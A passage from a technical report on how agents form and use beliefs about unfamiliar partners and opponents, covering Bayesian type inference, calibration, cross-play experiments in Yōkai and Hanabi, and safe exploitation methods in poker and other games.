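Adding types to the list usually brings the closest one nearer to the agent's true behaviour. If the agent goes left with probability 0.65 and the observer adds a type that does so with probability 0.6, the belief concentrates on that type, and the forecast is off by 0.05 instead of 0.15. With two types at 0.6 and 0.7, chance still decides which one is ahead, but this does little harm because each predicts the agent's moves fairly well, and the belief in either exceeds 0.999 in only about 2% of runs after 200 moves. Oelrich and colleagues therefore consider a dense or continuous set of models safer than a few that lie far apart.

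Tracking many types takes more computation because the observer has to calculate every type's predictions at every step, and Albrecht and colleagues note that the number of plausible types can grow dramatically with the size of the game. They suggest including a model that learns the agent's behaviour during the interaction. If this model becomes accurate, the belief gradually moves to it.

Gallego and colleagues argue that an agent that continually updates its beliefs about an opponent can adapt even if its model is misspecified. In the two-type example, however, continual updating produces the false certainty. Updating helps only if at least one of the models can change to fit the data.

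### A type for "none of these"

A simple learning model can serve as a "none of these" type. It goes left with a fixed but unknown probability, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first. Suppose the observer gives this type a prior of 0.01 and divides the rest equally between A and B. The table shows the beliefs when exactly 65% of the moves are to the left.

| Moves | Left moves | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in "none of these" |
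|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 65 | 0.49 | less than 0.001 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 130 | 0.003 | less than 0.001 | 0.997 |

The third type eventually becomes the most probable, and by then it also predicts left with probability 0.65. But after 20 moves the observer is still almost certain that the agent is type A. A higher prior on the third type would speed up the shift, but it would also make the observer doubt genuine type A agents for longer.

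The broad type also detects only the kinds of misfit it can represent. An agent that repeats four left moves and one right move goes left 80% of the time, so the belief in A grows even though the agent is completely predictable. If "none of these" simply means random play, it may be too weak an alternative. With 20 legal actions, random play gives each a probability of 0.05, so any wrong type will beat it if the probabilities that type gives the observed actions have a geometric mean above 0.05.

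A designer can instead broaden the existing types. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) infer which actions a partner can perform. Their first method simulates one plan for each hypothesis and compares it with what the partner did. This worked poorly with people, who often have several reasonable ways to do a task and don't always choose the best one. A person who avoids part of a kitchen may be unable to work there or may prefer another route.

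The second method compares the partner's behaviour with several different courses of action for each hypothesis. It estimated the players' abilities substantially better than the first method did on 225 recorded games of Overcooked played by 15 people.

### Tempered updates

Another option is to make each observation count for less. A *tempered* update raises the action probabilities to a power η between 0 and 1:

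b(θ | hₜ) ∝ P(θ) × [ π(a₀ | h₀, θ) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁, θ) ]^η

This does the opposite of the small β in variational training, which counts each action several times. When the true probability is 0.65, setting η = 0.1 reduces the average log odds after 200 moves from 40 to 4, so the belief in A is typically about 0.98. When both types fit equally badly, the belief in either almost never exceeds 0.999.

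Tempering slows learning when the true type is on the list. Against a genuine A agent, the average log odds correspond to a belief of 0.99 after about 9 moves with the ordinary update, but only after about 86 with η = 0.1. The tempered belief is then underconfident, so it isn't calibrated either. A fixed η also delays the collapse rather than preventing it. With η = 0.1, the log odds reach an average of 40 after 2,000 moves. With equal fit, the belief in one type again exceeds 0.999 in two thirds of runs after 20,000 moves. Designers could choose η by testing calibration on partners left out of training, but the best value depends on how far a future stranger is from the listed types.

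Adding the action probabilities instead of multiplying them, as in the alternative from the start of the report, avoids the collapse. The belief in A then settles at about 0.57 for the agent that goes left with probability 0.65, but at only 0.64 for an agent that really is type A. Albrecht and colleagues prove that when an agent's type changes at random, this update finds the true frequency of each type if, in the long run, the types never choose the same action and never randomise, but types A and B meet neither condition.

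### Tests that reject the whole set

As Albrecht and colleagues emphasise, a posterior compares types only with each other, so the observer has to check separately whether A explains the history well. An agent of type A would make about 160 left moves out of 200, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so a count of 130 would be extremely unlikely. At a significance level of 1%, a test on the number of left moves rejects A in about 99% of runs with the real agent, using the same moves that made the observer certain of A. After only 20 moves, the test usually wouldn't reject A, since 13 left moves are not unusual for that type.

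Counting moves is not enough when a type's action probabilities change during the game. Albrecht and colleagues developed a more general test, which works on a single type or on the observer's combined forecast from all types:

1. At each step, the program draws artificial actions from the hypothesised probabilities for the real history so far.
2. It scores the real and artificial sequences, for example by how probable each action was compared with the most probable action at that step.
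3. It rejects the hypothesis if the real sequence's score differs from the artificial ones by more than chance would plausibly allow.

The first experiments applied the test to agents whose action probabilities were set at random for each step, with 2, 10 or 20 actions. The hypothesis was correct in half of the 1,000 games for each setting. With suitable scores, the test made the right decision almost all the time, and each update took less than 10 milliseconds. A score that compared only the overall frequencies of actions failed to reject wrong hypotheses, because the agents all chose every action about equally often in the long run.

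The results were less consistent for agents that respond to the observer. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones, partly because the observer's behaviour never triggered the responses that would have revealed the difference. Accuracy improved considerably when the observer acted at random, though it stayed fairly low for one class of agents.

Rejecting the hypothesis doesn't tell the observer what the agent will do. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that the observer could then try another set of types or fall back on a cautious default plan. The test needs the probability of each action under the hypothesis. A variational model's decoder can supply these, but the designer of a type classifier would have to add a model of each type's actions.

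## Experiments with unfamiliar partners

Exact Bayesian updating can make an observer certain of a wrong answer if its list of types is incomplete. It is harder to tell whether trained agents make the same mistake with unfamiliar partners, because most of them never output a probability. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a card game in which a player can stop early if it believes the team has already won.

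### Ending a game of Yōkai early

Yōkai is a cooperative game. Most of the experiments use a version with two players and nine face-down cards, three in each of three colours. The team wins if the cards of each colour form a connected group at the end. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards and moves one card. The player then either turns over one of four hint cards or places a hint card that is already face up. A hint card shows one or two colours, and placing it on a card suggests that card's colour. Nobody can look at or move a card once it has a hint card on it. Unlike in Hanabi, a hint can be ambiguous or even false.

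The game lasts eight turns if the players use all four hint cards, but a player can end it at the start of a turn instead of looking at cards. If the cards are sorted, the team wins and scores 5 points for each hint card still face down and 2 for each one face up but unplaced. Each placed hint adds a point if it is correct and subtracts one if it isn't. If the cards are not sorted, the team gets none of these points.

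Suppose that after six turns the players have placed three correct hints and the fourth hint card is still face down. Stopping now scores 8 if the cards are sorted, whereas playing until the hints run out scores at most 4. If playing on would certainly win, stopping pays only when the probability that the cards are sorted is above 0.5. (Small penalties for losing, which apply during training, raise this threshold somewhat.)

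By then the player has looked at no more than six of the nine cards, so its belief about the others has to come from its partner's hints and moves. If the partner looked at two cards and put one next to the other, the two are probably the same colour. But this inference is sound only if the partner groups cards by colour.

### Results with partners from other training runs

Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared four training methods, with 12 random seeds for each:

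- **Plain self-play** is the baseline.
- **High-entropy training** is self-play with a larger bonus for choosing actions at random.
- **Other-Play** shows each player a randomly recoloured and rotated view of the board.
- **Off-belief learning** interprets past moves as if an earlier policy had made them.

The agents could always see the colours of cards they had already looked at, so that the experiments tested coordination separately from memory. Without this help, Other-Play agents learned almost nothing.

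| Method | Score, self-play | Score, cross-play | Ended early, self-play | Ended early, cross-play | Won if ended early, self-play | Won if ended early, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 89% | 35% | 92% | 50% |
| High-entropy training | 7.5 | 4.1 | 96% | 68% | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 90% | 75% | 93% | 83% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 89% | 61% | 90% | 75% |

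The last two columns show how often the decision to stop was justified. Every method stopped justifiably less often in cross-play, and all four drops are large compared with their standard errors. With three players, the win rate of plain self-play agents after stopping fell even further, from 73% to 17%. For a rough comparison, five people played 25 games in pairs. They ended 65% of the games early and won all of those.

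The agents also stopped less often in cross-play. This is unlikely to be learned caution, because they had never trained with an unfamiliar partner. Either the teams sorted the cards less often, or the signs that usually prompted an agent to stop appeared less often.

These win rates can't be read as points on a reliability diagram, because each one combines games in which the agent stopped at different levels of confidence. A perfectly calibrated agent that stops whenever its probability of winning is above 0.5 could win anywhere between 50% and 100% of the games it stops, depending on how clear the evidence usually is. A stranger's moves provide less clear evidence, so the win rate could fall even if the agent stayed calibrated. Even a 50% win rate may not mean that the agent was wrong to stop, because the threshold for stopping is lower when the agent might also lose by playing on.

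Still, overconfidence probably explains much of the drop. A network that has learned only its own conventions can misinterpret an unfamiliar partner's moves and stop in a position that looks won but isn't.

A variant of Other-Play supports this explanation. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried recolouring the board without rotating it. Of the games they ended early, the agents won practically all in self-play but only 55% in cross-play. Recolouring prevents conventions about particular colours, but agents can still develop conventions about places, such as moving the first colour they find towards the top left corner. With rotation alone, the cross-play rate was 85%, about the same as with rotation and recolouring together.

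Off-belief learning did worse in Yōkai than in Hanabi. From level 1 to level 5, its self-play score rose from 4.0 to 4.8, but its cross-play score did not improve consistently. Ruhdorfer and colleagues leave the reason open. One factor may be that hints in Yōkai can be false, so a random player's hint carries no information about the card, while in Hanabi even a random hint is true. The level-1 agent, which treats past moves as random, therefore has much less to learn from in Yōkai.

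### Card colours in the agents' hidden states

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also looked for beliefs inside the networks by training linear probes to predict the colour of the card at each position from an agent's hidden state. They trained the probes on 80% of the agent's self-play games and tested them on the rest and on cross-play games. For all methods, the probes were less accurate in cross-play.

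For cards that the agent had not looked at, the probes beat chance only when the agent was trained with Other-Play or off-belief learning. Yet with their usual partners, plain self-play agents won 92% of the games they ended early. Either their networks stored the colours in a form that a linear probe can't decode, or the agents learned when to stop without tracking every card.

Lower probe accuracy alone does not show overconfidence. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. If average confidence also falls to 50%, the belief may still be calibrated but less sharp, which is the right response to a partner whose moves are hard to interpret. If average confidence stays at 70%, the belief is overconfident. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report accuracy but not confidence.

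The probes are also subject to covariate shift, since they were trained only on self-play. A hidden state in cross-play might contain the same information in a form that the probes were not trained to decode.

### Why agreement between seeds says little about strangers

In Hanabi, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores has almost disappeared. The best two-player result that Ruhdorfer and colleagues quote is 24.47 points in cross-play and 24.48 in self-play. It comes from high-entropy training, which *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) introduced to narrow this gap. The method gives agents a bonus for randomness during training, which discourages them from committing to an arbitrary convention. After training, each agent takes its most probable action. In one set of experiments, increasing the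 weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score fell only from 24.51 to 24.48.

Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from every starting point. They illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions. The team earns 2 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, loses 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earns 1 if either chooses the third. With a small bonus, the players settle on the first action in some training runs and the second in others, but with a large enough bonus they come to prefer the third in every run.

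If every seed leads to practically the same policy, pairing agents from two seeds is almost the same as self-play, because each agent is right to act as if its partner shares its conventions. A partner produced by a different method might not share them. As described earlier, agents trained with off-belief learning score far lower in Hanabi with partners that prefer rank hints or imitate people than with each other.

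Agents can also score equally well with familiar and unfamiliar partners because they all learned the same poor strategy. In three-player Yōkai, high-entropy agents learned to end the game on the first turn, before anyone had looked at a card. They scored 0.9 in both self-play and cross-play, so there was no gap between seeds, but stopping was almost never justified and they won only 3% to 4% of their games.

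Cross-play scores are still somewhat useful for predicting how an agent will do with other partners. In their work on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues selected the Hanabi agent with the best cross-play score and found that it could also play with people, although they don't expect this to hold in every game.

Dizdarević and colleagues built a harder test for Hanabi, in which the partners are neural networks that imitate people. The networks first learned from more than 100,000 two-player games and 46,000 three-player games, then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from the human style. Other researchers can access the networks only through a server, which limits how far they can tailor agents to them. Dizdarević and colleagues report that current methods have significant difficulty with these partners. Their baselines include off-belief learning and an agent based on the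 language model DeepSeek-R1.

An optional second part of the challenge uses log loss, a proper scoring rule, to score predictions of unfamiliar human players' next actions. It does not score predictions of their types.

### When an opponent model helps

A belief about an opponent might also help an agent play against opponents it never trained with. Petran and Edelkamp (2027) tested this in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, released in October 2026, using a game where two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid. Each agent sees only the cells within a radius of two in thick fog and five in thin fog. A transformer takes the learner's recent observations and outputs a heatmap, which gives each cell a probability of being the opponent's next destination. The learner receives this heatmap as an extra input, while a baseline agent plays without it.

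Petran and Edelkamp trained both agents against a greedy opponent that heads for the nearest food, then tested them against two others. A simple opponent picks its food at random, and a tracker sees the whole map and tries to reach the food nearest the learner before the learner does. The table shows how much more food the learner collected than the baseline on a map with seven scattered pieces, in the setting where both agents trained well. For the last column, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the heatmap with zeros after training.

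| Opponent | Fog | Advantage with heatmap | Advantage with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple | thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Simple | thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The heatmap seems to help against the simple opponent, although in thick fog the advantage was no larger than its standard deviation over three training runs. This opponent was new to the learner, but the transformer had already seen it in earlier training, so the result doesn't show how the belief performs against an unfamiliar opponent.

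The tracker was the only opponent new to both, and against it the advantage almost disappeared. Petran and Edelkamp attribute this to the tracker's goal depending on the learner, so that predicting the goal adds little to what the learner already knows. The heatmap may also have been inaccurate for an unfamiliar opponent, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Blanking the heatmap removed the advantage in five of the six cases, so the learner was probably using the heatmap, though the unusual input may have caused some of the drop. In another setting, where the baseline often trained badly, an advantage of 0.28 to 0.92 pieces remained after blanking. The opponent model had helped there mainly by making training more stable. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a good belief about its opponent.

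Petran and Edelkamp did not measure the heatmap's calibration, and the heatmap is hard to interpret as probabilities because their training method blurs the correct destination over the surrounding cells. With the smallest blur they used, a destination away from the edges keeps only about 32% of the probability. Even if that destination were fully predictable, the network would therefore learn to give it about 0.32, and would look underconfident in a test on single cells.

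### Language-model agents

Language models can state beliefs about another agent in words or numbers, which makes those beliefs easier to score. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point by choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise, and the hider gets the opposite. Some opponents are programs that keep explicit beliefs about the model's next move, so the correct answers are known.

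Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves raised its average result as seeker from −13.5 to +2.3 over 50 rounds against one such opponent. But in a separate test, a version that had also learned to write out its reasoning steps predicted the opponent's action probabilities badly, with a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 0.5. Good play doesn't require accurate probabilities in this game, because every forecast above 0.5 leads to the same move.

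Another version learned to predict the action probabilities directly. Its error was 0.012 when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, but 0.052 when the model had to infer them from the history. After further training in which half of the examples left out the description, the error without it was about a third lower than after the same amount of training that always included it. However, predictions became worse for the simplest of the three opponents.

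Xie and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model. Its reports of what the opponent believed had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess. In another test, it chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own reports and in 96.3% when the prompt supplied the opponent's true beliefs, so it was much better at using correct beliefs than at forming them.

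Li, Chen and colleagues (*Mind or Message?*, 2026) studied 160 negotiations between language-model agents with hidden priorities over five issues. Afterwards, a model read the transcript from one agent's position and named the partner's top priority. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was better at predicting what the partner would name as the agent's top priority (72.5%), even though the partner was often wrong. The conversation apparently gave both sides a similar picture of what each had said, which didn't always match what each wanted.

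The model's guesses about the partner were also biased toward its own priorities. Li and colleagues gave it the same transcripts but changed the priorities it was assigned. It identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched the partner's, compared with 51.6% when they were reversed. Testing an agent with partners that resemble it can therefore make its beliefs look more accurate than they would be with different partners.

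The model's stated confidence is the closest thing to a calibration result in these experiments. It averaged about 0.53 over 2,560 answers, of which about 54% were correct. If the confidence refers to the top priority, average confidence almost matched accuracy. But it averaged 0.537 for correct answers and 0.520 for wrong ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. This is close to a belief that always returns the prior, which is calibrated but uninformative. All the answers came from one model, so others may behave differently.

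### Reliability curves for held-out types

None of the studies above contains a reliability diagram for beliefs about agents of unfamiliar types. Four others have some of the necessary parts, but measure something else:

- **ICMAPE.** The calibration test by Hu and colleagues, described earlier, covers an environment rather than another agent, with test runs like those in training.
- **Votes among language models.** *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) includes reliability diagrams for groups of models. They compare the share of models that vote for an answer with how often the answer is correct, so they don't concern beliefs about a partner.
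- **Intentions in conversation.** Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, give an agent a probability distribution over three to five possible intentions of its partner. The agent asks questions when the distribution is spread out and pursues its goal when it is concentrated. The evaluation covers only the quality of the dialogue. The agent scored 3.45 overall, slightly above the 3.38 of a version that was told the true intention, so this score can't show whether the belief was correct.
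- **A teammate's ability.** *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) scores a belief about a type directly. The type is a number called depth, which describes how capable the teammate is. The score is the square root of the average squared distance between the depths in the belief and the true depth, and lower is better.

The depth score, where lower is better, rewards overconfidence. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that a teammate's depth is 4 and a 30% chance that it is 2. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected score of 1.27, while putting all the probability on 4 gives 0.60. Under a strictly proper score, such as log loss, reporting the actual probabilities would have the better expected score.

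Other work may contain calibration curves for unfamiliar partners, but they are hard to produce because a classifier has no correct answer to give when an agent's type is missing from its list. Testers need new agents that still belong to a known category. Shen's game, described earlier, meets this need because every new opponent is either an ally or an enemy. A tester could record the probability the model assigns to each new opponent being an enemy, then compare those probabilities with how often the opponents are enemies. Shen's comparison of agents against new opponents reports only the agents' rewards.

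## Acting on the belief: the cost of error and the safeguards

A miscalibrated belief harms an agent only if it changes what the agent does. For example, an agent might have to decide once whether to exploit an opponent. Exploiting yields 10 against type A and −20 against type B, while a safe action yields 2 against either. If p is the probability of type A, exploiting yields 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20 on average, which is more than 2 only if p is above 22/30, or about 0.733.

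The table shows what four agents earn on average when the evidence supports a probability of 0.60 and when it supports 0.90.

| Agent | Evidence supports 0.60 | Evidence supports 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct belief | 2 | 7 |
| Acts on the likeliest type | −2 | 7 |
| States 0.95 in both cases | −2 | 7 |
| States the prior, 0.50, in both cases | 2 | 2 |

The second agent exploits whenever p is above 0.5, so it makes mistakes between 0.5 and 0.733. The third agent weighs the payoffs by their probabilities, as it should, but its overconfidence leads it to the same choices as the second. It gets no benefit from having a distribution. The fourth agent, whose belief has collapsed to the prior, never loses 20 points but misses a good opportunity. (An agent that acts on one random draw from the correct belief, in the manner of LIOM, would average −0.4 in the first case.)

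A calibration error affects this decision only if it moves the probability across 0.733. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.95 when the evidence supports 0.80 still correctly exploits. An average such as ECE doesn't show whether errors move the probability across that threshold.

Overconfidence also affects whether the agent looks for more evidence. Suppose it can give up 3 points to take a test that reveals the opponent's type before it decides. If it assigns type A a probability of 0.60, the test is worthwhile: the agent would exploit type A and play safe against type B, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 − 3 = 3.8. If it assigns type A a probability of 0.95, it expects 6.6 with the test and 8.5 from exploiting immediately, so it skips the test. When the true probability is 0.60, it then earns −2 on average. The agent that acts on the most likely type would never take the test,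 since it treats the type as known.

### How optimisation finds the belief's errors

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value favours actions that its belief overvalues, as in the Hanabi search experiments described earlier. Suppose an agent compares 20 risky actions that are all worth 0, and errors in its belief shift each estimate independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 20 averages about 1.87. If a safe action is worth 1, the agent will reject it in about 97% of cases.

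An exact posterior doesn't cause this problem, because the values computed from it are correct on average even for the actions the agent selects. With a learned belief, training makes the problem worse, because reinforcement learning repeats the comparison millions of times and moves the policy towards whatever the belief overvalues, which may include histories that were rare in the belief network's training data.

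Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found the same effect in two-player Texas hold'em. They modeled an overly aggressive program called Orange from the frequencies of its actions over a million games, then computed strategies that relied on this model to different degrees. The strategies that relied on it most won the most against the model but did markedly worse against Orange itself. When the model came from fewer than 100,000 games, strategies that relied on it more won less against Orange and were easier for other opponents to beat.

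### What is proved about the mean and the mode

Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, considers an opponent that plays a fixed but unknown strategy. In a single game, the agent's expected payoff under its belief about that strategy equals its payoff against the posterior mean, which is the average of the strategies in the belief. The best response to the posterior mean is therefore the best response to the whole belief.

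The average has to cover complete plans. If one type always goes left twice and another always goes right twice, a 50/50 belief gives left-left a probability of 0.5. Averaging each move separately, as in Shen's merged policies, would wrongly give 0.25.

The result also shows when the spread of a belief matters. The best action in a single game is the same against an opponent that has a 0.60 probability of being type A and one that randomly behaves like A in 60% of games. But giving up 3 points to learn the opponent's type is worthwhile only in the first case.

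The posterior mean is hard to compute in games with hidden cards, so Ganzfried uses the mode, the single most probable strategy. This can reduce the agent's expected payoff while it has little data. Suppose exploiting earns 10 points if the opponent folds and loses 20 if it calls, playing safe earns 2, and the agent initially considers all folding rates from 0 to 1 equally likely. After it sees one fold, the most probable folding rate is 1, but the mean is 2/3. An agent that responds to the mode exploits and expects 10 points, although the expected payoff under its full belief is 0. After two folds, the mean is 3/4, and an agent that responds to the mean exploits too.

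With enough data of the right kind, the difference disappears. Ganzfried proves that the belief concentrates on the opponent's true strategy, and its mode converges to that strategy, under two conditions. The agent must have a set of strategies whose results, taken together, would differ for any two opponent strategies, and it must keep using each of them in a positive share of games.

An agent can reach every situation in which the opponent acts and still be unable to identify the opponent's type. In the earlier poker example with a King and a Jack, the observer sees every bet but never the cards, so it can't distinguish a straightforward opponent from a deceptive one. An agent that always plays the best response to its current model may also never try the actions that would correct the model. Johanson and Bowling had a similar problem in practice. A million games of Orange against itself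 were useless for computing a response, because their model contained only guesses about Orange's play in situations that it avoided. Games against a program that never folds gave much better results because they forced Orange into more of those situations.

Ganzfried tested the method in Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single round of betting, against 100 random opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end, the agent that responded to the mode won $0.573 per hand, close to the $0.576 possible with full knowledge of the opponent. Three other agents considered only ten candidate strategies. Averaging them by posterior probability won $0.557, drawing a single candidate won $0.547, and using the most likely candidate won $0.537. The best equilibrium strategy for each opponent won $0.173.

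These opponents came from the prior that the agents assumed. If the belief is wrong, so is its mean. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* warns that a full best response to a wrong estimate can be highly *exploitable*: a well-prepared opponent could win a lot from it. The opponent may even have played cautiously at first, planning to become aggressive once the agent adapts.

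### Mixing exploitation with a safe strategy

The simplest safeguard is to follow the belief only part of the time. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, analyse this in matching pennies, where the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Their agent plays the best response to its belief with probability λ and otherwise flips a coin, which is the equilibrium strategy.

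Against an opponent that always plays heads, an agent with λ = 0.5 earns 0.5 if it correctly expects heads and −0.5 if it expects tails. It could have earned 1, so it falls short by 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. In general, the shortfall is 1 − λ when the agent's belief is right and 1 + λ when it is wrong. Li and colleagues prove that no strategy can reduce one shortfall without increasing the other. They extend the result to games that move between states, where the best possible tradeoff is known only up to a constant factor.

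The guarantee holds even for the worst possible error, so it doesn't require a calibrated belief. An agent that knew its belief was calibrated would have no reason to mix, because the best response to that belief would give it the highest average payoff. Mixing protects the agent against miscalibration, and how much it should mix depends on how often the belief is wrong, which the method doesn't estimate.

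### Restricted Nash and data-biased responses

Poker players can do better than simple mixing by using a *restricted Nash response*. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, compute this strategy by solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play anything. The result is an equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1. For values in between, they prove that no strategy that is equally or less exploitable wins more against the model.

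They tested it in Texas hold'em against eight programs. The table shows results for strategies aimed at one of them, A60, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80 | Average over eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −22 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 93 | 41 | 56 |

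The best response to A60 did almost as badly against A80 as folding every hand, although A80 is a weak program. The restricted response gave up almost three quarters of the winnings against A60 but had the highest average.

The method works without a calibrated belief, but someone has to choose p. A single value is also a poor description of a model that is accurate in common situations and mostly guesswork in rare ones. Johanson and Bowling therefore set the probability separately for each situation, based on the number n of times they have seen the opponent act there. One of their formulas is

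confidence = P_max × n / (s + n)

where P_max is an upper limit and s determines how quickly confidence grows. With s = 1 and P_max = 1, the modified game forces the opponent to follow the model half the time after one observation and 90% of the time after nine. In situations with no observations, the opponent is completely free.

With this formula, the resulting *data-biased responses* no longer did worse against the real Orange as P_max increased. The method also worked with small amounts of data and with data from Orange's games against itself. But a version that gave the model equal weight in every situation observed at least once still overfitted, so guesses about unseen situations were not the only cause of overfitting.

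For P_max = 1, the formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. The strategy maximises the agent's expected payoff under the least favourable prior from a large set, where each prior has the weight of at most s imaginary observations per situation. This protects the agent from a bad choice of prior as long as the data come from the current opponent. If the opponent changes, the counts from the previous opponent still produce high confidence.

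### Switching on results instead of confidence

An agent could instead switch to a safe policy whenever its belief is too spread out. This rule fails when it is most needed, because it cannot distinguish an overconfident belief from a well-founded one. In the first example, the agent with the 0.95 belief would never switch.

*Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu et al., 2022) presents a method called GSCU. Before play, GSCU learns a vector representation of opponents' policies and trains one policy that takes this vector as input. During play, it updates a belief over the vector, and an *adversarial bandit* algorithm chooses between this "greedy" policy and a fixed conservative one. Such algorithms favour the option that has earned more so far, and they do not require the rewards to come from a fixed distribution.

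Despite its name, GSCU switches between policies based on rewards and doesn't require a calibrated belief. Fu and colleagues derive a better regret bound for switching than for always using either policy, where *regret* is the shortfall from the best fixed policy in hindsight. In tests that included familiar, unfamiliar and adaptive opponents, GSCU did better than earlier methods.

The weakness is that the agent has to lose before it switches. Johanson and Bowling note that luck affects poker results so much that detecting a difference of 0.01 bets per game can take over a million games. A difference ten times as large would still take over 10,000 games to detect.

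An agent also needs good strategies to choose from. Johanson and colleagues' agent used a bandit algorithm to choose among four strategies, each aimed at a different program, in matches of 1,000 hands. Against two programs from other teams, it did poorly when its strategies were best responses, but won more than a near-equilibrium strategy did when they were restricted Nash responses.

### Training against the worst mix of partners

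Restricted Nash responses rely on the guarantee that comes with an equilibrium strategy, and cooperative games such as Hanabi lack that guarantee. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) instead changes how often the policy trains with each partner. While the policy learns to do well with the current mix of partners, the algorithm shifts the mix towards those with whom the policy earns the least. Another version shifts it towards those with the highest regret, the gap between what the policy earns and what the best policy for that partner would earn. This version does not favour partners with whom every policy does badly.

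The ideal solution maximizes the worst-case return over the training partners, however often each one actually occurs. If a new partner's action probabilities differ from some training partner's by less than ε in total, the guaranteed return falls by at most ε × T² × r / 2, where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward per step.

This bound quickly becomes useless. Villin and colleagues tested the method in a three-round prisoner's dilemma with rewards of up to 5 and ε = 0.5, so the guaranteed return falls by as much as 11.25. The guarantee on the training partners was only 3, so the bound for new partners can be negative, which is uninformative because returns can't be negative. The measured results with 512 new partners were much better than the bound (see table).

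| Training partners | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix that minimises return | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Mix that maximises regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal frequencies | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Copies of the agent | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

The policy trained on the return-minimising mix had the best worst case but also a regret of 9. Its worst training partner always defects, so training came to pair it only with that partner, and it never learned how to respond to cooperation. Two agents that always defect earn 3 points each over three rounds, 9 fewer than each would earn if both cooperated.

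In a cooking game, the same version averaged 196 points with new partners, compared with 151 for equal frequencies. Its worst return fell from 225 with training partners to 66 with new ones. Its largest regret stayed at about 266, so some of the new partners may have been less capable.

The method doesn't need a calibrated belief and probably makes calibration less likely. The policies in the cooking game are recurrent networks whose weights encode a prior learned from a deliberately pessimistic mix of partners. With ordinary partners, any implicit belief would tend to overestimate how likely the difficult types are.

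### Ensembles and conformal sets

An ensemble averages the beliefs of several networks trained separately, for example from different random seeds. If five networks give type A probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the average is 0.59 and the agent in the first example plays safe. With only the first network, it would exploit. The log loss of the average belief is never higher than the average of the networks' log losses. If the opponent in this example is type B, the average belief has a log loss of 0.89, while the networks' log losses average 1.80.

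The members of an ensemble must make different errors, though they need not be calibrated. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, such as misreading a colour hint that a stranger uses differently from every training partner. They are more likely to disagree when the history itself looks unusual, so ensembles are better suited to covariate shift than to a familiar signal with a new meaning.

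*Conformal prediction* replaces a probability with a set of possible actions. Suppose a designer tests a model on one decision from each of 99 players and finds that in 90 cases it gave the player's actual action a probability of at least 0.20. For the next player, the agent considers every action that the model gives at least that probability. If the model gives folding 0.70, calling 0.25 and raising 0.05, the set contains folding and calling. The agent can then choose the move with the best worst-case result over that set.

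If the new player comes from the same population as the 99, the set contains the true action with probability at least 90%, even if the model is badly calibrated. An overconfident model often gives the true action a very low probability, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger.

But the 90% is an average over players, so coverage could be 100% for four fifths of them and 50% for the rest. The guarantee doesn't apply if a player comes from a different population, or if the agent changes its policy and so reaches different situations. The sets also cover the opponent's next action rather than its type, so they don't show how the opponent will behave later. None of the experiments in this section tests conformal sets.

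### SafeAdapt-Poker

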